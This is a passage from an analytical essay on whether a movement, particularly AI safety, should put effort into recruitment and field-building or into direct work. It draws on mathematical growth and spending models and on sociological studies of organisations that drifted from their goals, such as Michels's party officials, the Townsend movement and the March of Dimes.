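Multipliers don't include what a movement learns from direct work. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a way to detect deception in language models and it fails. Her work would add nothing to a multiplier, but other researchers can avoid the same mistake, and people who train students can stop recommending the method. If she had spent the year recruiting, the movement would have learned something about recruiting instead of about detecting deception.

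Howie himself raised the main difficulty with the argument, which is that a movement can also gain knowledge by recruiting people who already have it. A field that needs expertise in computer security will get it faster by recruiting a security engineer than by training one. But somebody has to be able to tell a good security engineer from a bad one, which takes some knowledge of the subject. This is one reason people argue about how much research experience field-builders need.

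He also argued that the most valuable skills and contacts may be specific to a cause, and that people often gain them through object-level work. Someone from 80,000 Hours thought that running a local group was among the best things a student could do for a future career, especially one in effective altruism. They made an exception for students who want to do research and would give up a research project to run a group. This exception matters in AI safety, where many groups hope their members will become researchers.

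These arguments apply much more to some kinds of meta work than to others. One commenter concluded that if a movement mainly needs people with deep expertise, good judgement and a willingness to take risks, it should do less grassroots promotion, more direct work, and more meta work within particular subfields. A programme that arranges for a student to spend several months on experiments with a mentor is meta work, but the student acquires skills specific to AI safety that they would not get from a general talk about doing good.

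### Plans too vague to test

Feedback is more useful to someone who has made a prediction. An organiser who expected ten of her 50 participants to apply for research jobs learns something if only two do, whereas one who hoped to "build the community" can count almost any outcome as progress.

In April 2021 Mark Xu wrote a dialogue with a partly imagined defender of meta work, in which he complained that people doing meta work in effective altruism often acted without a model of how their actions would make the world better. He argued that GiveWell's estimates come from a model anyone can inspect, so a reader who doubts an estimate can ask which assumption is wrong. But people comparing two meta projects, he wrote, were in effect looking at each and declaring that it had "12 goodness" or "10 goodness".

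This left large questions open, including how much a student group adds when it persuades someone to take up the work. It adds a whole career if she would never otherwise have considered it, but only the time saved if she would have come to it later anyway. Xu thought the difference was a factor of 10 to 50.

Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that meeting people at Oxford who already cared about AI safety might have led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. If the group brought a 30-year career forward by six months, it added one sixtieth of what it would have added by creating that career. If only the next five years matter, because very powerful AI will arrive by then, it added a tenth. Counting former members who have jobs in AI safety doesn't distinguish the careers a group created from those it brought forward.

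Xu also joked that Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, would turn down the movement's plan for meta work because it was too vague to check. A commenter replied that 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism had both been through Y Combinator's programme, and that the Centre's plans were more concrete than the commenter's own had been when interviewing there. This is a good answer to the joke, but an investor may back capable founders whose plan is still vague, so acceptance by Y Combinator does not show that the plans were testable.

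The defender in Xu's dialogue has a stronger reply. Meta work has many possible goals, and circumstances change so fast that a fixed agenda would be out of date within a week. Insisting on explicit models might also override the intuitions of people who know the work and push them towards whatever they can measure. Shah's example gives good reason to worry about this. But an organiser can make predictions without turning them into targets. She can write down what she expects this year's members to be doing in two years, keep changing her programme in the meantime, and then compare her prediction with what they are doing.

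Without such predictions, people have to rely on faith. Issawiki's *How meta should AI safety be?* describes wavering between making it easy and exciting to become an AI safety researcher and just doing the work. The note's case for improving the community ends with an appeal to trust that better AI safety work will follow.

### The same problem in AI safety research

Schubert thought that people are biased against meta work, because the effects of direct work are usually easier to see and understand. Wildeford agreed about people in general but not about effective altruists. Schubert suspected that they had the bias too, though less strongly, and wanted more data.

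If Schubert is right, a movement may do too little meta work. But his explanation assumes that the results of direct work are easier to see, so it supports the claim that meta work gets worse feedback rather than rebutting it. Because the benefits of meta work are hard to see, a movement could both do too little of it and do it badly.

Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, disagrees about the feedback itself. In a comment that Bergal included in her post, he wrote that field-building "often has more social contact and shorter feedback loops than other types of work". He was explaining why the work can be rewarding and gave no examples, but a weekend retreat could be one. The organizer can see by Sunday whether the students are talking to the researchers and can find out a month later who has applied for a fellowship, while a researcher may work for a year before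 she knows whether an idea is any good.

Levin is probably right that field-builders get some feedback quickly, but the earliest feedback is about interest and applications, which are proxies. Someone running a retreat does not find out any sooner than a researcher whether the risk of a catastrophe has gone down.

The feedback on meta work also seems worse when compared with feedback on bednets than with feedback on AI safety research. Shah thought that uncertainty about counterfactuals was less of a problem for most object-level causes, in part because of randomised trials. A commenter objected that a trial can show what an intervention does, but not whether a particular donation paid for something that would not have happened otherwise. The commenter also said that work on existential risk shares many of the problems Shah had found in meta work. Organisations in that field run many activities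 of unequal value, several organisations may have helped to draw in the same person, and it is very hard to know whether someone else would have dealt with the risk anyway. Xu similarly thought that concrete answers were not much easier to get in AI safety than in meta work, though he could at least break the big questions in AI safety into smaller ones.

People in AI safety disagree widely about what the field's research achieves. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter said that most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field, and that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand what is at stake and what might reduce the risk. If that is correct, the number of researchers a programme produces is a poor measure of how much good it does, even if they all publish good papers.

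Someone choosing between research and recruitment does not always need to know how much good the research does. If a researcher can use a year to recruit two people who will each do a year of equally good research, recruiting is twice as good as doing her own work, however much a year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe. She does need to know whether the recruits would have joined anyway and how good their work is. If each had a 50% chance of joining without her, the expected gain falls from two years of research to one, the same as doing the work herself. If their work is also half as good as hers, recruiting is worth half as much as doing the work herself. These two things are easier to find out than how much the research lowers the risk, and mentors and employers can judge the quality of a recruit's work within a year or two.

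This comparison works only if the recruits do much the same kind of research as she does, and it doesn't help if the whole line of research is a mistake. A researcher whose experiments keep failing can notice and change direction, but someone who recruits students into the same line of research will hear about the failure later, from other people, and may have recruited several more cohorts by then. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that people who do object-level work should spend more of their time on field-building. That would shorten the delay, because some of the recruiters would already know the experiments were failing.

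## Mathematical models of how much to spend on growth

Recruiting takes time to produce results, so whether a researcher should recruit or get on with her own work depends partly on how much time her recruits will have to contribute. In mathematical models of this choice, the best plan can be for everyone to recruit or for no one to, and a small change in the assumptions sometimes switches the best plan from one to the other.

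### A fixed deadline

As an illustration, take a movement of *N* people who are all equally good at everything. A share *s* of them recruit and the rest do direct work. Each recruiter brings in *g* new people a year, so the movement grows at the rate

dN/dt = g·s·N.

There is a deadline *T* years away, after which direct work is no use. The movement's total output is the direct work its members do before then:

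output = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − s)·N dt.

One unit of output is one person's direct work for a year.

When *x* years remain, a member doing direct work produces one unit a year. A member who recruits brings in *g* people a year, each of whom can do *x* years of direct work, so recruiting is worth at least *g* × *x* units a year. Recruiting is therefore better as long as more than 1/*g* years remain. In this model the hundredth recruiter brings in as many people a year as the first, so the best plan is for everyone to recruit until 1/*g* years before the deadline and then switch to direct work.

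If *g* is 0.5, each recruiter brings in one person every two years, and the movement should switch from recruiting to direct work two years before the deadline. With ten years to go, a single founder who follows this plan has a movement of about 55 people by year 8. They produce about 109 units in the last two years, compared with 10 if the founder does direct work for all ten years. With three years to go, the founder should switch after one year, and the plan produces 3.3 units instead of 3.

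An even split throughout, like the one Kaufman and Wildeford aimed for in their own efforts, produces 22 units over ten years. Over three years it produces 2.2, which is worse than not recruiting at all.

The best plan also does badly if the deadline comes earlier or growth is slower than expected. A movement that plans to switch at year 8 produces nothing if the deadline comes then instead of at year 10. One that switches at year 6 produces 40 units if the deadline comes at year 8 and 80 if it comes at year 10. Switching two years too early therefore loses about a quarter of the possible output, compared with all of it for switching two years too late. If each recruiter brings in only 0.2 people a year, a movement that waits until year 8 to switch produces slightly less by year 10 than it would have by never recruiting.

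### An unknown deadline

Most movements don't know their deadline. Replace it with a constant chance *h* each year that the opportunity ends. A person who starts direct work can then expect to do 1/*h* years of it. If a movement of *N* people recruits for *τ* years and then switches, its expected output is

(N/h) · e^((g − h)·τ).

When *g* is larger than *h*, expected output rises the longer the movement waits. With *g* at 0.5 and *h* at 0.1, a founder who starts direct work now can expect to produce 10 units. Waiting a year raises this to 15, and waiting ten years raises it to 546, although there is a 63% chance that the opportunity will have gone by then. However long the movement has already waited, another year adds almost half to its expected output. If its members make this comparison every year, they never switch to direct work and so produce nothing.

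A movement that keeps half its people on direct work from the start avoids this. But its expected output in the model is infinite, because the movement grows faster than the risk accumulates. No real movement can keep growing at this rate, since one that began with a single founder would outnumber the world's population in about 91 years.

Real growth slows as a movement runs out of people who might join. Suppose *g* starts at 0.5 and falls in proportion to the share of potential members who have already joined. The movement should then recruit until *g* has fallen to *h*, which happens when 80% of potential members have joined if *h* is 0.1, and when 40% have joined if *h* is 0.3. This adds the stopping point that the yearly comparison lacked, but a movement can use it only if it knows how many people might ever join.

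### Changing the other assumptions

The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that every recruiter is equally productive. More plausibly, the first few recruiters reach the people who are easiest to persuade. Suppose that *R* recruiters together bring in 2√*R* people a year. One recruiter then brings in two people, four bring in four, and a hundred bring in only twenty. An extra recruiter adds about 1/√*R* people a year. With *x* years left, an extra recruiter is worth more than an extra direct worker until there are *x*² recruiters. A movement of 100 people with five years left should therefore have 25 recruiters and 75 direct workers. It should cut the number of recruiters to 16 when four years are left and to one in the last year.

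A movement of 1,000 people in the same position should also have 25 recruiters, which is 2.5% of its members instead of 25%. The right number of recruiters depends on how many people are left to persuade and how much time remains, so a fixed share such as Todd's 10–20% can suit a movement of one size and not another.

The other assumptions can be changed one at a time in the simple model, with one founder, a ten-year deadline and *g* at 0.5:

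| Assumption | Best year to switch | Output of the best plan | Direct work throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 8 | 109 | 10 |
| People leave at a rate of 20% a year | 7.4 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Switching to direct work takes a year of retraining | 7 | 66 | 10 |
| Recruits are half as good at both jobs | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Each direct worker attracts 0.2 people a year | 7.4 | 138 | 32 |

Recruiting loses much of its advantage when people leave, because recruits must stay long enough to be useful. If people leave as fast as recruiters can bring them in, recruiting is never worthwhile.

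The retraining figure depends on everyone being able to switch eventually. If Kaufman was right that a movement built for growth cannot switch, the best plan in the simple model produces nothing. If some members can switch, the share needed for the plan to match doing direct work throughout depends on the time available: about one in eleven over ten years, but about ten in eleven over three.

A movement can also avoid the switch. If the founder recruits for all ten years and every recruit goes straight into direct work, the recruits produce 25 units in total. This is far below 109, but two and a half times what the founder could do alone. A programme that trains researchers works roughly this way.

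Recruits who are half as good at both recruiting and direct work slow the movement's growth as well as its direct work. If they recruit just as well and are only worse at direct work, the best plan still produces about 55 units, and the time to switch hardly changes. Such a movement could keep growing quickly for years before anyone discovered that its members were not very good at direct work.

The last row models a weak version of Wildeford's claim that good work is the best recruiter. Recruiting is still better, but by a factor of about four instead of eleven. If direct workers attracted as many people as full-time recruiters do, nobody should recruit full-time.

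Training also takes time. The organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that a very junior student needs at least three years of it, which would leave at most two years for research if five years are left. A recruiter would then have to add one student every two years, rather than one every five, to match the direct work she could have done herself.

### The value of one recruit

Wage's 80,000 Hours essay *The haste consideration* (2012) predates the debate about the meta trap and contains the argument to which Schubert gave so much weight. Wage guesses that most people, if they are strategic, could in less than two years persuade one person who is at least as good as they are at improving the world.

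He then compares two lives. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then do as much good as you can. In the second, you spend the two years persuading one such person, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and then do nothing more yourself. The second life does at least as much good, because your recruit replaces you. The next two years are therefore plausibly worth more than all the rest of your life. Wage argues that this holds even if you could later recruit ten people in the first life, because your recruit is at least as good as you at improving the world and so will do something at least as valuable.

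The answer is correct, but it compares recruiting with two years of doing nothing, and a researcher needs to compare it with two years of research. If she has 42 years left, she gives up two years of work to gain a colleague for 40 years, but if the deadline is three years away, she gives up the same two years to gain a colleague for one. Wage's guess is equivalent to a *g* of at least 0.5, and the argument has the same difficulty as the model with no deadline, because each recruit can repeat the reasoning and spend the next two years recruiting.

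Wage also concluded that years of study in which a person does nothing altruistic are a major loss. But study is an investment too, and two years of graduate school that double what someone achieves in every later year add as much as persuading one equally able person to join.

A more detailed estimate comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, who distinguished how much people know about a movement from how favourably they view it. He considered first a movement that will reach a certain size whatever anyone does. Recruiting then only makes it reach that size sooner, and the benefit is

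(eventual size − current size) × time gained.

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people is growing by 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its future forward by a day, which adds the work of 90,000 people for a day, or about 250 years of work, so each recruit adds about 25 years. If the movement will reach only 20,000, each recruit adds 2.5 years of work, and if it will reach 10 million, 2,500 years.

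The formula applies only if the recruits speed up everything that follows. Signing up ten people who already consider themselves almost members does not do this, and Cotton-Barratt suggested discounting such work by up to a factor of ten. He also warned that recruiting now may have much less long-term effect if something outside the movement drives its growth, such as the spread of a new technology. This may be true of AI safety, since AI companies' releases also get people interested in it.

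A deadline changes the result even more, because the formula must then use the movement's size at the deadline instead of its eventual size. If the deadline is five years away, a movement that keeps growing by 10 people a day will gain 18,250 members before then. Ten recruits who bring that growth forward by a day therefore add 18,250 days of work, or five years each, which is just the work they do themselves before the deadline. The formula gives a recruit a very large value only if the movement has time to become very large.

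For effective altruism itself, Cotton-Barratt estimated that a recruit was worth about $300,000 of direct work, when he put the average member's contribution at $5,000 a year. He had reduced this figure from $700,000, which was based on an average of the sizes the movement might eventually reach. Most of that average came from a one-in-ten chance that the movement would reach about 50 million people. His median size of a million people would give about $200,000 instead of $700,000, and his low estimate of 50,000 people would give about $17,000. He wrote that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", though he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

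He was more confident that growing quickly could be a mistake if it made people hostile. Suppose the movement of 10,000 is heading for a million members, and a controversial stunt brings in 300 people but permanently puts off 1% of potential members. The stunt puts the movement's growth a month ahead, which adds about 82,000 years of work. But the movement also ends up 10,000 people smaller, and so loses 200,000 years of work over twenty years.

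Cotton-Barratt concluded that a few more resources should shift from direct work on poverty to growth. He gave nearly the opposite advice for reducing existential risk. That field had too little credible direct work to attract people, so he thought that doing some, and explaining why it helped, was one of the best ways to grow. In a 2017 foreword, he added a factor he had left out. Larger movements put more effort into communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value, and the best community for some problems might be quite small.

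### A movement with no deadline

Nuño Sempere, mentored by Philip Trammell, built two models that, unlike these, include money a movement can save, invest and spend later.

The earlier one is in Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, an unfinished draft. Members can do direct work, recruit or earn money, and the movement can also hire outsiders. Membership *L* changes according to

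dL/dt = r·L + β·(k^λ · R^(1−λ))^δ,

where *r* is negative if members drift away, *k* is spending on recruitment and *R* is the number of recruiters. Sempere let β, the ease of recruiting, change over time. In his example 5% of members leave each year, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.44, so doubling both the money and the recruiters brings in only 36% more people.

He found that the best amount to spend on recruitment does not depend on how big or rich the movement is at the start, as in the example with 25 recruiters. A movement should keep spending on recruitment until it is no better than investing the money, and the amount this takes depends on how hard people are to recruit. A small movement that cannot afford this amount should spend nearly all its money on recruitment for a while.

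In the long run, except in a borderline case, almost all of the labour should go to either direct work or recruitment. Which one depends on several growth rates, and Sempere's example lies almost exactly on the border. His formula favours direct work if recruiting gets easier by 1% a year, but recruitment if it gets easier by 1.1%. Nobody can estimate that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point over the long run.

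This would hardly matter for a very long time, because at 1.1% the share of labour in direct work would halve only about every 500 years. Sempere also compared the best plan with a rule of thumb under which half the members recruit, half do direct work and the movement spends 1% of its capital a year. Labour in direct work grows at 3% a year under the best plan and 2.7% under the rule. The comparison leaves out how much direct work is done at the start under each, but it suggests that an even split is not a terrible long-run policy for a movement that lasts for centuries.

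The later version, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021), reached a different result about people. Under assumptions Sempere considered reasonable, the movement stops growing at some size, and the shares of members who recruit and who do direct work both settle at constant levels. A simple example shows why growth can stop. If each year *R* recruiters bring in 2√*R* people and 10% of members leave, a movement cannot sustain more than 400 members even if all of them recruit, because 400 recruiters bring in 40 people and 40 leave.

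In the later version, money still goes almost entirely to either recruitment or direct work, depending on where it can replace labour more effectively. Sempere described the case where recruitment takes nearly all the money as "Ponzi-esque". Even then, a constant share of members does direct work, so a high percentage of spending on meta work does not by itself show that a movement has stopped doing anything else.

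These results apply only to a patient movement, meaning one whose discount rate, including the yearly risk of a catastrophe, is below a certain limit. The limit is the return on capital minus the product of productivity growth and a measure of how fast returns diminish. With the draft's figures of 6%, 3% and 1.1, it is 2.7% a year, so the results don't apply for someone who thinks there is a 3% chance each year that advanced AI will make the movement's work irrelevant. Sempere also left out the possibility that the movement's work lowers the risk, as well as research that makes later work more efficient. Both matter a great deal in AI safety.

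*Movement building and investing to give later* assumes that many people will adopt longtermism, the view that the far future matters most, only through slow contact with people who already hold it. If so, a funder who saves for thirty years could be unable to use that money to gain the recruits that starting earlier would have brought.

### Spending before advanced AI arrives

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models spending when the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets a deadline of unknown date. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, a single funder with about $4 billion divides its money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers and savings. As research and influence grow, the chance that AGI goes well rises in an S-shaped curve, so extra money achieves little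 at first, then a lot, then little again. A program searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest overall chance of success.

Spending on research and spending on influence both have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more influence. Influence also falls by half in under three years.

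Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year, while they estimated actual spending at 3% at most. The recommended rate was highest when the median date for AGI was 2030 and safety was hard. It was about 12% when the median was 2040 and the difficulty was medium. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040 in October 2022. In July 2026 its list of questions showed October 2032, so the cases with a median of 2030 are now closer to the forecasts.

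The advice to spend faster does not determine how much should go to growth. Cook and Corlouer counted skilled researchers as part of the stock of research and accepted that community building could be a form of influence, so a funder could follow their schedule by paying for fellowships, experiments or lobbying.

A second model, in an appendix to the same work, is closer to the question. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and can use some of it up on direct work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the stock grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% eventually. In the early years, the best plan uses at most about 3% of the stock a year on direct work if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030.

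In every case, direct work peaks after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The peak comes late because, around the most likely year, waiting a little longer hardly changes the chance that AGI arrives in a given month, while the stock is still growing by at least 20% a year. The movement is again comparing a growth rate with the rate at which its opportunity disappears, and the growth rate is still higher.

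The result is therefore only as reliable as the assumed growth rate. It also assumes that AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the first few years, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a higher probability in those years would require more direct work at the start. The commenter's suspicion seems justified as a warning against following the plan literally, even if the mathematics is right.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a separate model, which keeps the calculation manageable by letting donors choose how much to spend only once every ten years. Shorter timelines again favor faster spending. But if AGI may arrive within ten years, donors make only one decision before then, so the model cannot be used to work out when in that decade they should move from growth to direct work.

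### Which inputs anyone has measured

Some of the models' inputs come from records. Cook and Corlouer took their 8.5% long-run return on capital from the history of the American stock market. They also used the $243.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given for work on risks from AI, which they divided between research and influence by roughly judging each grant. Cotton-Barratt used the membership of Giving What We Can, which had roughly doubled each year.

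Past growth can be a poor guide even when the figures are accurate. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the movement's money was growing by 20% a year, because it had grown from about $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. But $17 billion of the 2022 total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after they published. Without his fortune, growth was about 6% a year. They had also tested 5% growth, which lowered the best rate of spending but left it above what funders were actually spending.

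Most of the other inputs are guesses, including Sempere's assumption that 5% of members leave each year, the rates at which returns diminish, the eventual size of the movement and the shape of the curve for success. Cook and Corlouer's main model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes on each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". When he varied nearly all the inputs at once, the best fixed rate of spending was 4–6% a year, near the bottom of the original range.

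None of these authors measured *g*, the number of people a recruiter adds who would not otherwise have joined. It can't be calculated from the doubling of Giving What We Can's membership, because some members would have joined without a recruiter and the total does not show how many people were recruiting. Yet the choice between growth and direct work depends most directly on *g*. With five years left and Wage's 0.5 recruits a year, a year of recruiting is worth 2.5 years of direct work. If only 60% of those recruits are additional and each needs two years of training, it is worth 0.9 years.

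## Historical studies of organisations that came to serve their own survival

The simple growth model assumes that a movement can recruit for years and then move everyone to direct work at once. Kaufman doubted this but gave no examples. Sociologists have been collecting possible examples since before the First World War. They call the problem goal displacement, in which an organisation's methods, or its own survival, replace its stated goal. Wildeford's Club Club is the extreme case because it never had a goal other than its own survival.

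### Why officials protect the organisation

Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was the first socialist party to reach a million members and promised equality and democracy, but Michels left because he thought its leaders were building an undemocratic machine. In 1911 he published a book arguing that the same thing happens in every organisation. Tolbert and Hiatt's review of later research, *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, quotes his summary: "Who says organization, says oligarchy" (rule by a few).

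In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book, Michels first described workers' groups that tried hard to control their leaders. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and he could not negotiate over wages until every member had signed a document authorising him. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that any of them would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot.

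Growth makes such arrangements unworkable. Ten thousand members cannot meet often in one place, so they delegate decisions to a few people. As the delegates' work gets more complicated, it takes skill and knowledge that most members lack. The German party's early local agents kept their ordinary jobs and received at most a small temporary payment, but salaried officials mostly replaced them. Eventually only the officials understand how the organisation runs, and members feel unable to do without them. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a dispute with ordinary party members about the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three.

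This explains how officials gain power, but they could still use it to pursue the original goal. The next step in the argument is that they depend on the organisation for their income. Tolbert and Hiatt quote Michels's remark that for the leaders, losing their posts "would be a financial disaster". Officials therefore avoid anything that might lead the state to shut the organisation down, even if it is what the members joined to do. A revolutionary party can become cautious in this way without voting to give up the revolution.

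The party also ran a school in Berlin, founded in 1906, to train officials for itself and the trade unions. The party and the unions paid for the teaching and the pupils' living costs, and supported families who had lost a breadwinner's wages. Of the 141 students in Michels's figures, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got a job in the party or a union as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work. He dates the figures to 1910–11, but they probably cover several years, because the first three courses had only 31, 33 and 26 pupils.

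About 55% of the students who did not already have such a job therefore got one, which would be a respectable placement rate for a training programme today. But this rate shows only that the labour movement was hiring officials, and Michels worried about the number of officials. A fellowship in AI safety could report an equally good rate if most of its graduates went on to run other fellowships. Michels also noticed that students who returned to manual work tended to resent the party for encouraging them to study. People who train for a field that has no job for them may feel the same.

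Michels wrote as a disappointed former member, and he later supported Mussolini. Critics cited in the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* reject his theory as too deterministic, and Jacobin grants only that large parties tend to behave as he described. Half of his argument explains how members lose control of the leaders they elected. That has little to do with meta organisations, because the participants in an AI safety course never elected the people who run it. His point about income does apply, since someone who is paid to recruit has a reason to believe that the movement needs more recruiting.

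### How rules become ends in themselves

The American sociologist Robert Merton showed how people could lose sight of a goal even when, unlike the officials Michels described, they had nothing to gain. *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) reprints his 1940 essay on bureaucracies, where staff apply general rules to large numbers of cases.

A bureaucracy works well only if its staff follow the rules reliably. To make sure they do, it encourages a stronger devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even in a case that nobody foresaw when writing them. The office then fails in that case because of the same devotion that makes it efficient in general.

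Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. American officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American expedition, in a ship flying the American flag. The officials, who gained nothing from the ruling, said they could not treat the expedition's base as American soil without interfering in an international question.

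Merton agreed that careers matter, because pensions and promotion by seniority reward officials for conforming. But he thought it "much too facile and partly erroneous" to explain their resistance to change by their interests alone. He argued that people also take pride in doing a job the way they learned to do it, and gave the example of pickpockets, who enjoy pulling off a difficult theft.

This seems the more likely danger for meta organisations, whose staff mostly believe in what they do. Suppose a programme begins by teaching undergraduates because hardly anyone else is interested in AI safety. Its staff become very good at finding and teaching them. Five years later the field mainly needs experienced engineers, but the staff go on improving the undergraduate course. Merton used the term "trained incapacity" for skills that become blind spots when conditions change. A donor who looked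 only for selfish motives would miss the problem. The staff would probably miss it too, since Merton thought members of a group seldom fully notice it.

Merton supported his argument with anecdotes, and he was writing mainly about government offices whose staff expect to keep their jobs for life. Staff at a small charity that has to apply for a new grant every year are less secure, which should make them quicker to change, provided the funder asks what the charity has achieved and not just whether it carried out its plan.

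### The Townsend movement

Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, proposed in 1933 that the American government should pay a pension to every citizen who retired at 60. Recipients would have to spend the money within 30 days, which was supposed to help end the Depression. According to the encyclopedia entry *Townsend Plan*, he opened a headquarters on New Year's Day 1934, and within a year more than a thousand clubs were campaigning for the pension. By 1936 the organisation claimed over three and a half million members and had more than twenty million signatures on its petitions.

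The movement then declined. *Townsend Clubs*, another encyclopedia entry, attributes the decline partly to the federal social security programmes becoming more effective and partly to quarrels over whom to support for president in 1936.

The clubs outlasted the enthusiasm that had created them. In a 1955 article on how the organisation adapted to its decline, Sheldon Messinger found that its leaders had become more concerned with keeping it going than with winning the pension. They sold members products such as vitamins to bring in money, and the clubs became largely social.

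Records from 1936 show that the Townsend movement was already running a business when it was close to its peak. Townsend's co-founder, Robert Clements, was a real estate broker, and according to the History News Network he earned commission. Clements told Congress, in testimony published by the Social Security Administration, that members and other people sent in labels from soap packets and similar goods, and the manufacturers paid the organisation a percentage of the wholesale price. He denied that the organisation encouraged members to buy from particular merchants.

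Time's *The Congress Men Money Methods* reports that Townsend urged Clements to hire salaried organisers for a membership drive, writing that "there might be millions in it", by which he could have meant members or dollars. Accountants told the committee that the organisation's early books were so muddled that a reasonable audit would cost about $40,000. The inquiry was partly an attempt to discredit the movement, so its evidence is likely to be one-sided, but Clements himself described the payments from manufacturers.

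The Townsend organisation sold products and chased new members even while it was running one of the largest petition campaigns in the country, so these activities alone do not show that an organisation has lost its purpose. The difference later was that little of the campaign remained. This supports Wildeford's suggestion that people looking for a meta trap should compare the amounts of meta and object-level work.

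### The polio foundation

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, in 1938. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, thousands of its volunteers worked against the disease for two decades. Much of their work was meta work, since they raised money for scientific research. That research led to a vaccine in the 1950s, and the foundation, having largely finished its job, had to decide what to do next.

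David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in a 1957 book. According to *The Volunteers*, a review of the book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the last chapter discusses what happens to an organisation that has fulfilled its function. Tolbert and Hiatt write that by then the foundation had a full-time administrative staff, long-term contracts for facilities and extensive experience managing volunteers. Rather than disband, it took up birth defects, which they call a much broader goal and presumably a harder one.

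A broad goal suits an organisation whose staff want it to last. Birth defects have many causes, so no single discovery could put the foundation out of work again. But the same was true of most diseases that researchers had not yet solved, so the choice does not show the leaders' motives. Tolbert and Hiatt note that such studies rarely say outright that leaders were protecting their own positions, even when they come close to saying it.

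The decision may also have been a good one. A network of volunteers who can raise money for medical research takes years to build, and closing the foundation would have thrown that network away. Suppose the foundation could raise $10 million for birth defects, $6 million of which would otherwise have gone to equally good causes. Its survival then added $4 million. If all $10 million would have gone to such causes anyway, its survival added nothing, and the money spent running it was lost. The staff had an obvious interest in concluding that the foundation's survival added money, so they were badly placed to decide alone.

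The case is evidence both for and against meta work. Before the vaccine, the foundation grew very large and also achieved its purpose. The danger came afterwards, because the people deciding whether to close it or continue had jobs that depended on the decision.

### Temperance and poor people's movements

An organisation can keep its original goal and still stop being useful. In 1955 Joseph Gusfield published a study of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned for total abstinence from alcohol. The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and drinking afterwards became respectable in much of the middle class. The union could have asked people to drink moderately, but it continued to demand abstinence. Gusfield found that it became less concerned with reforming poor drinkers and more indignant about respectable ones. Its local leaders also became less likely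 to come from the upper middle class.

The Townsend organisation survived by working less towards its goal, while the temperance union kept its goal after most of the public had rejected it. A donor who checked only whether the union still believed in abstinence would have found nothing wrong.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward attacked organisation-building more directly in their 1977 book *Poor People's Movements*. They studied protests by unemployed people and industrial workers in the 1930s and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. They argued that poor people won concessions through disruption, such as strikes and sit-ins. Organisers believed that only permanent organisations with large memberships could make these gains last, so they concentrated on recruitment and good relations with officials. In Piven and Cloward's account, this drew people away from the disruption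 that had given them their power.

If unrest lasts three years and a national organisation takes two years to build, organisers have only one year to use it before the unrest ends. But Piven and Cloward's claim depends on what protesters would have done otherwise. They thought that periods of mass unrest were short whatever organisers did, so building an organisation deprived the poor only of what they could have won before the unrest ended. Piven and Cloward cannot show directly how much that was.

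Other researchers disagreed about the effects of professional leadership. Tolbert and Hiatt report that some agreed with Piven and Cloward that it made movements tamer in their goals and tactics, while others found that this was far from inevitable. In a 1988 study, Suzanne Staggenborg found that professional leaders did make movements more cautious but also helped to keep them from collapsing, which matters because a group that collapses can no longer pursue its purpose.

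### When organisations drift and when they do not

None of these studies shows how common drift is, because the researchers chose striking cases. Suppose a hundred organisations each solve the problem they set out to solve, then ninety close quietly and ten look for a new problem. A sociologist studying what happens to organisations after success will write about one of the ten. The published studies would look much the same if the numbers were reversed. To estimate how often drift happens, someone would have to list all the organisations of some kind that began in a given period and find out what happened to each.

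Researchers have learned more about the conditions that make drift likely. In 1966 Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that the outcome Michels had described was only one of several. What happens to a movement's organisations depends on how the public feels about the cause, how the organisations compete or cooperate, whether they succeed or fail, and how their leaders behave.

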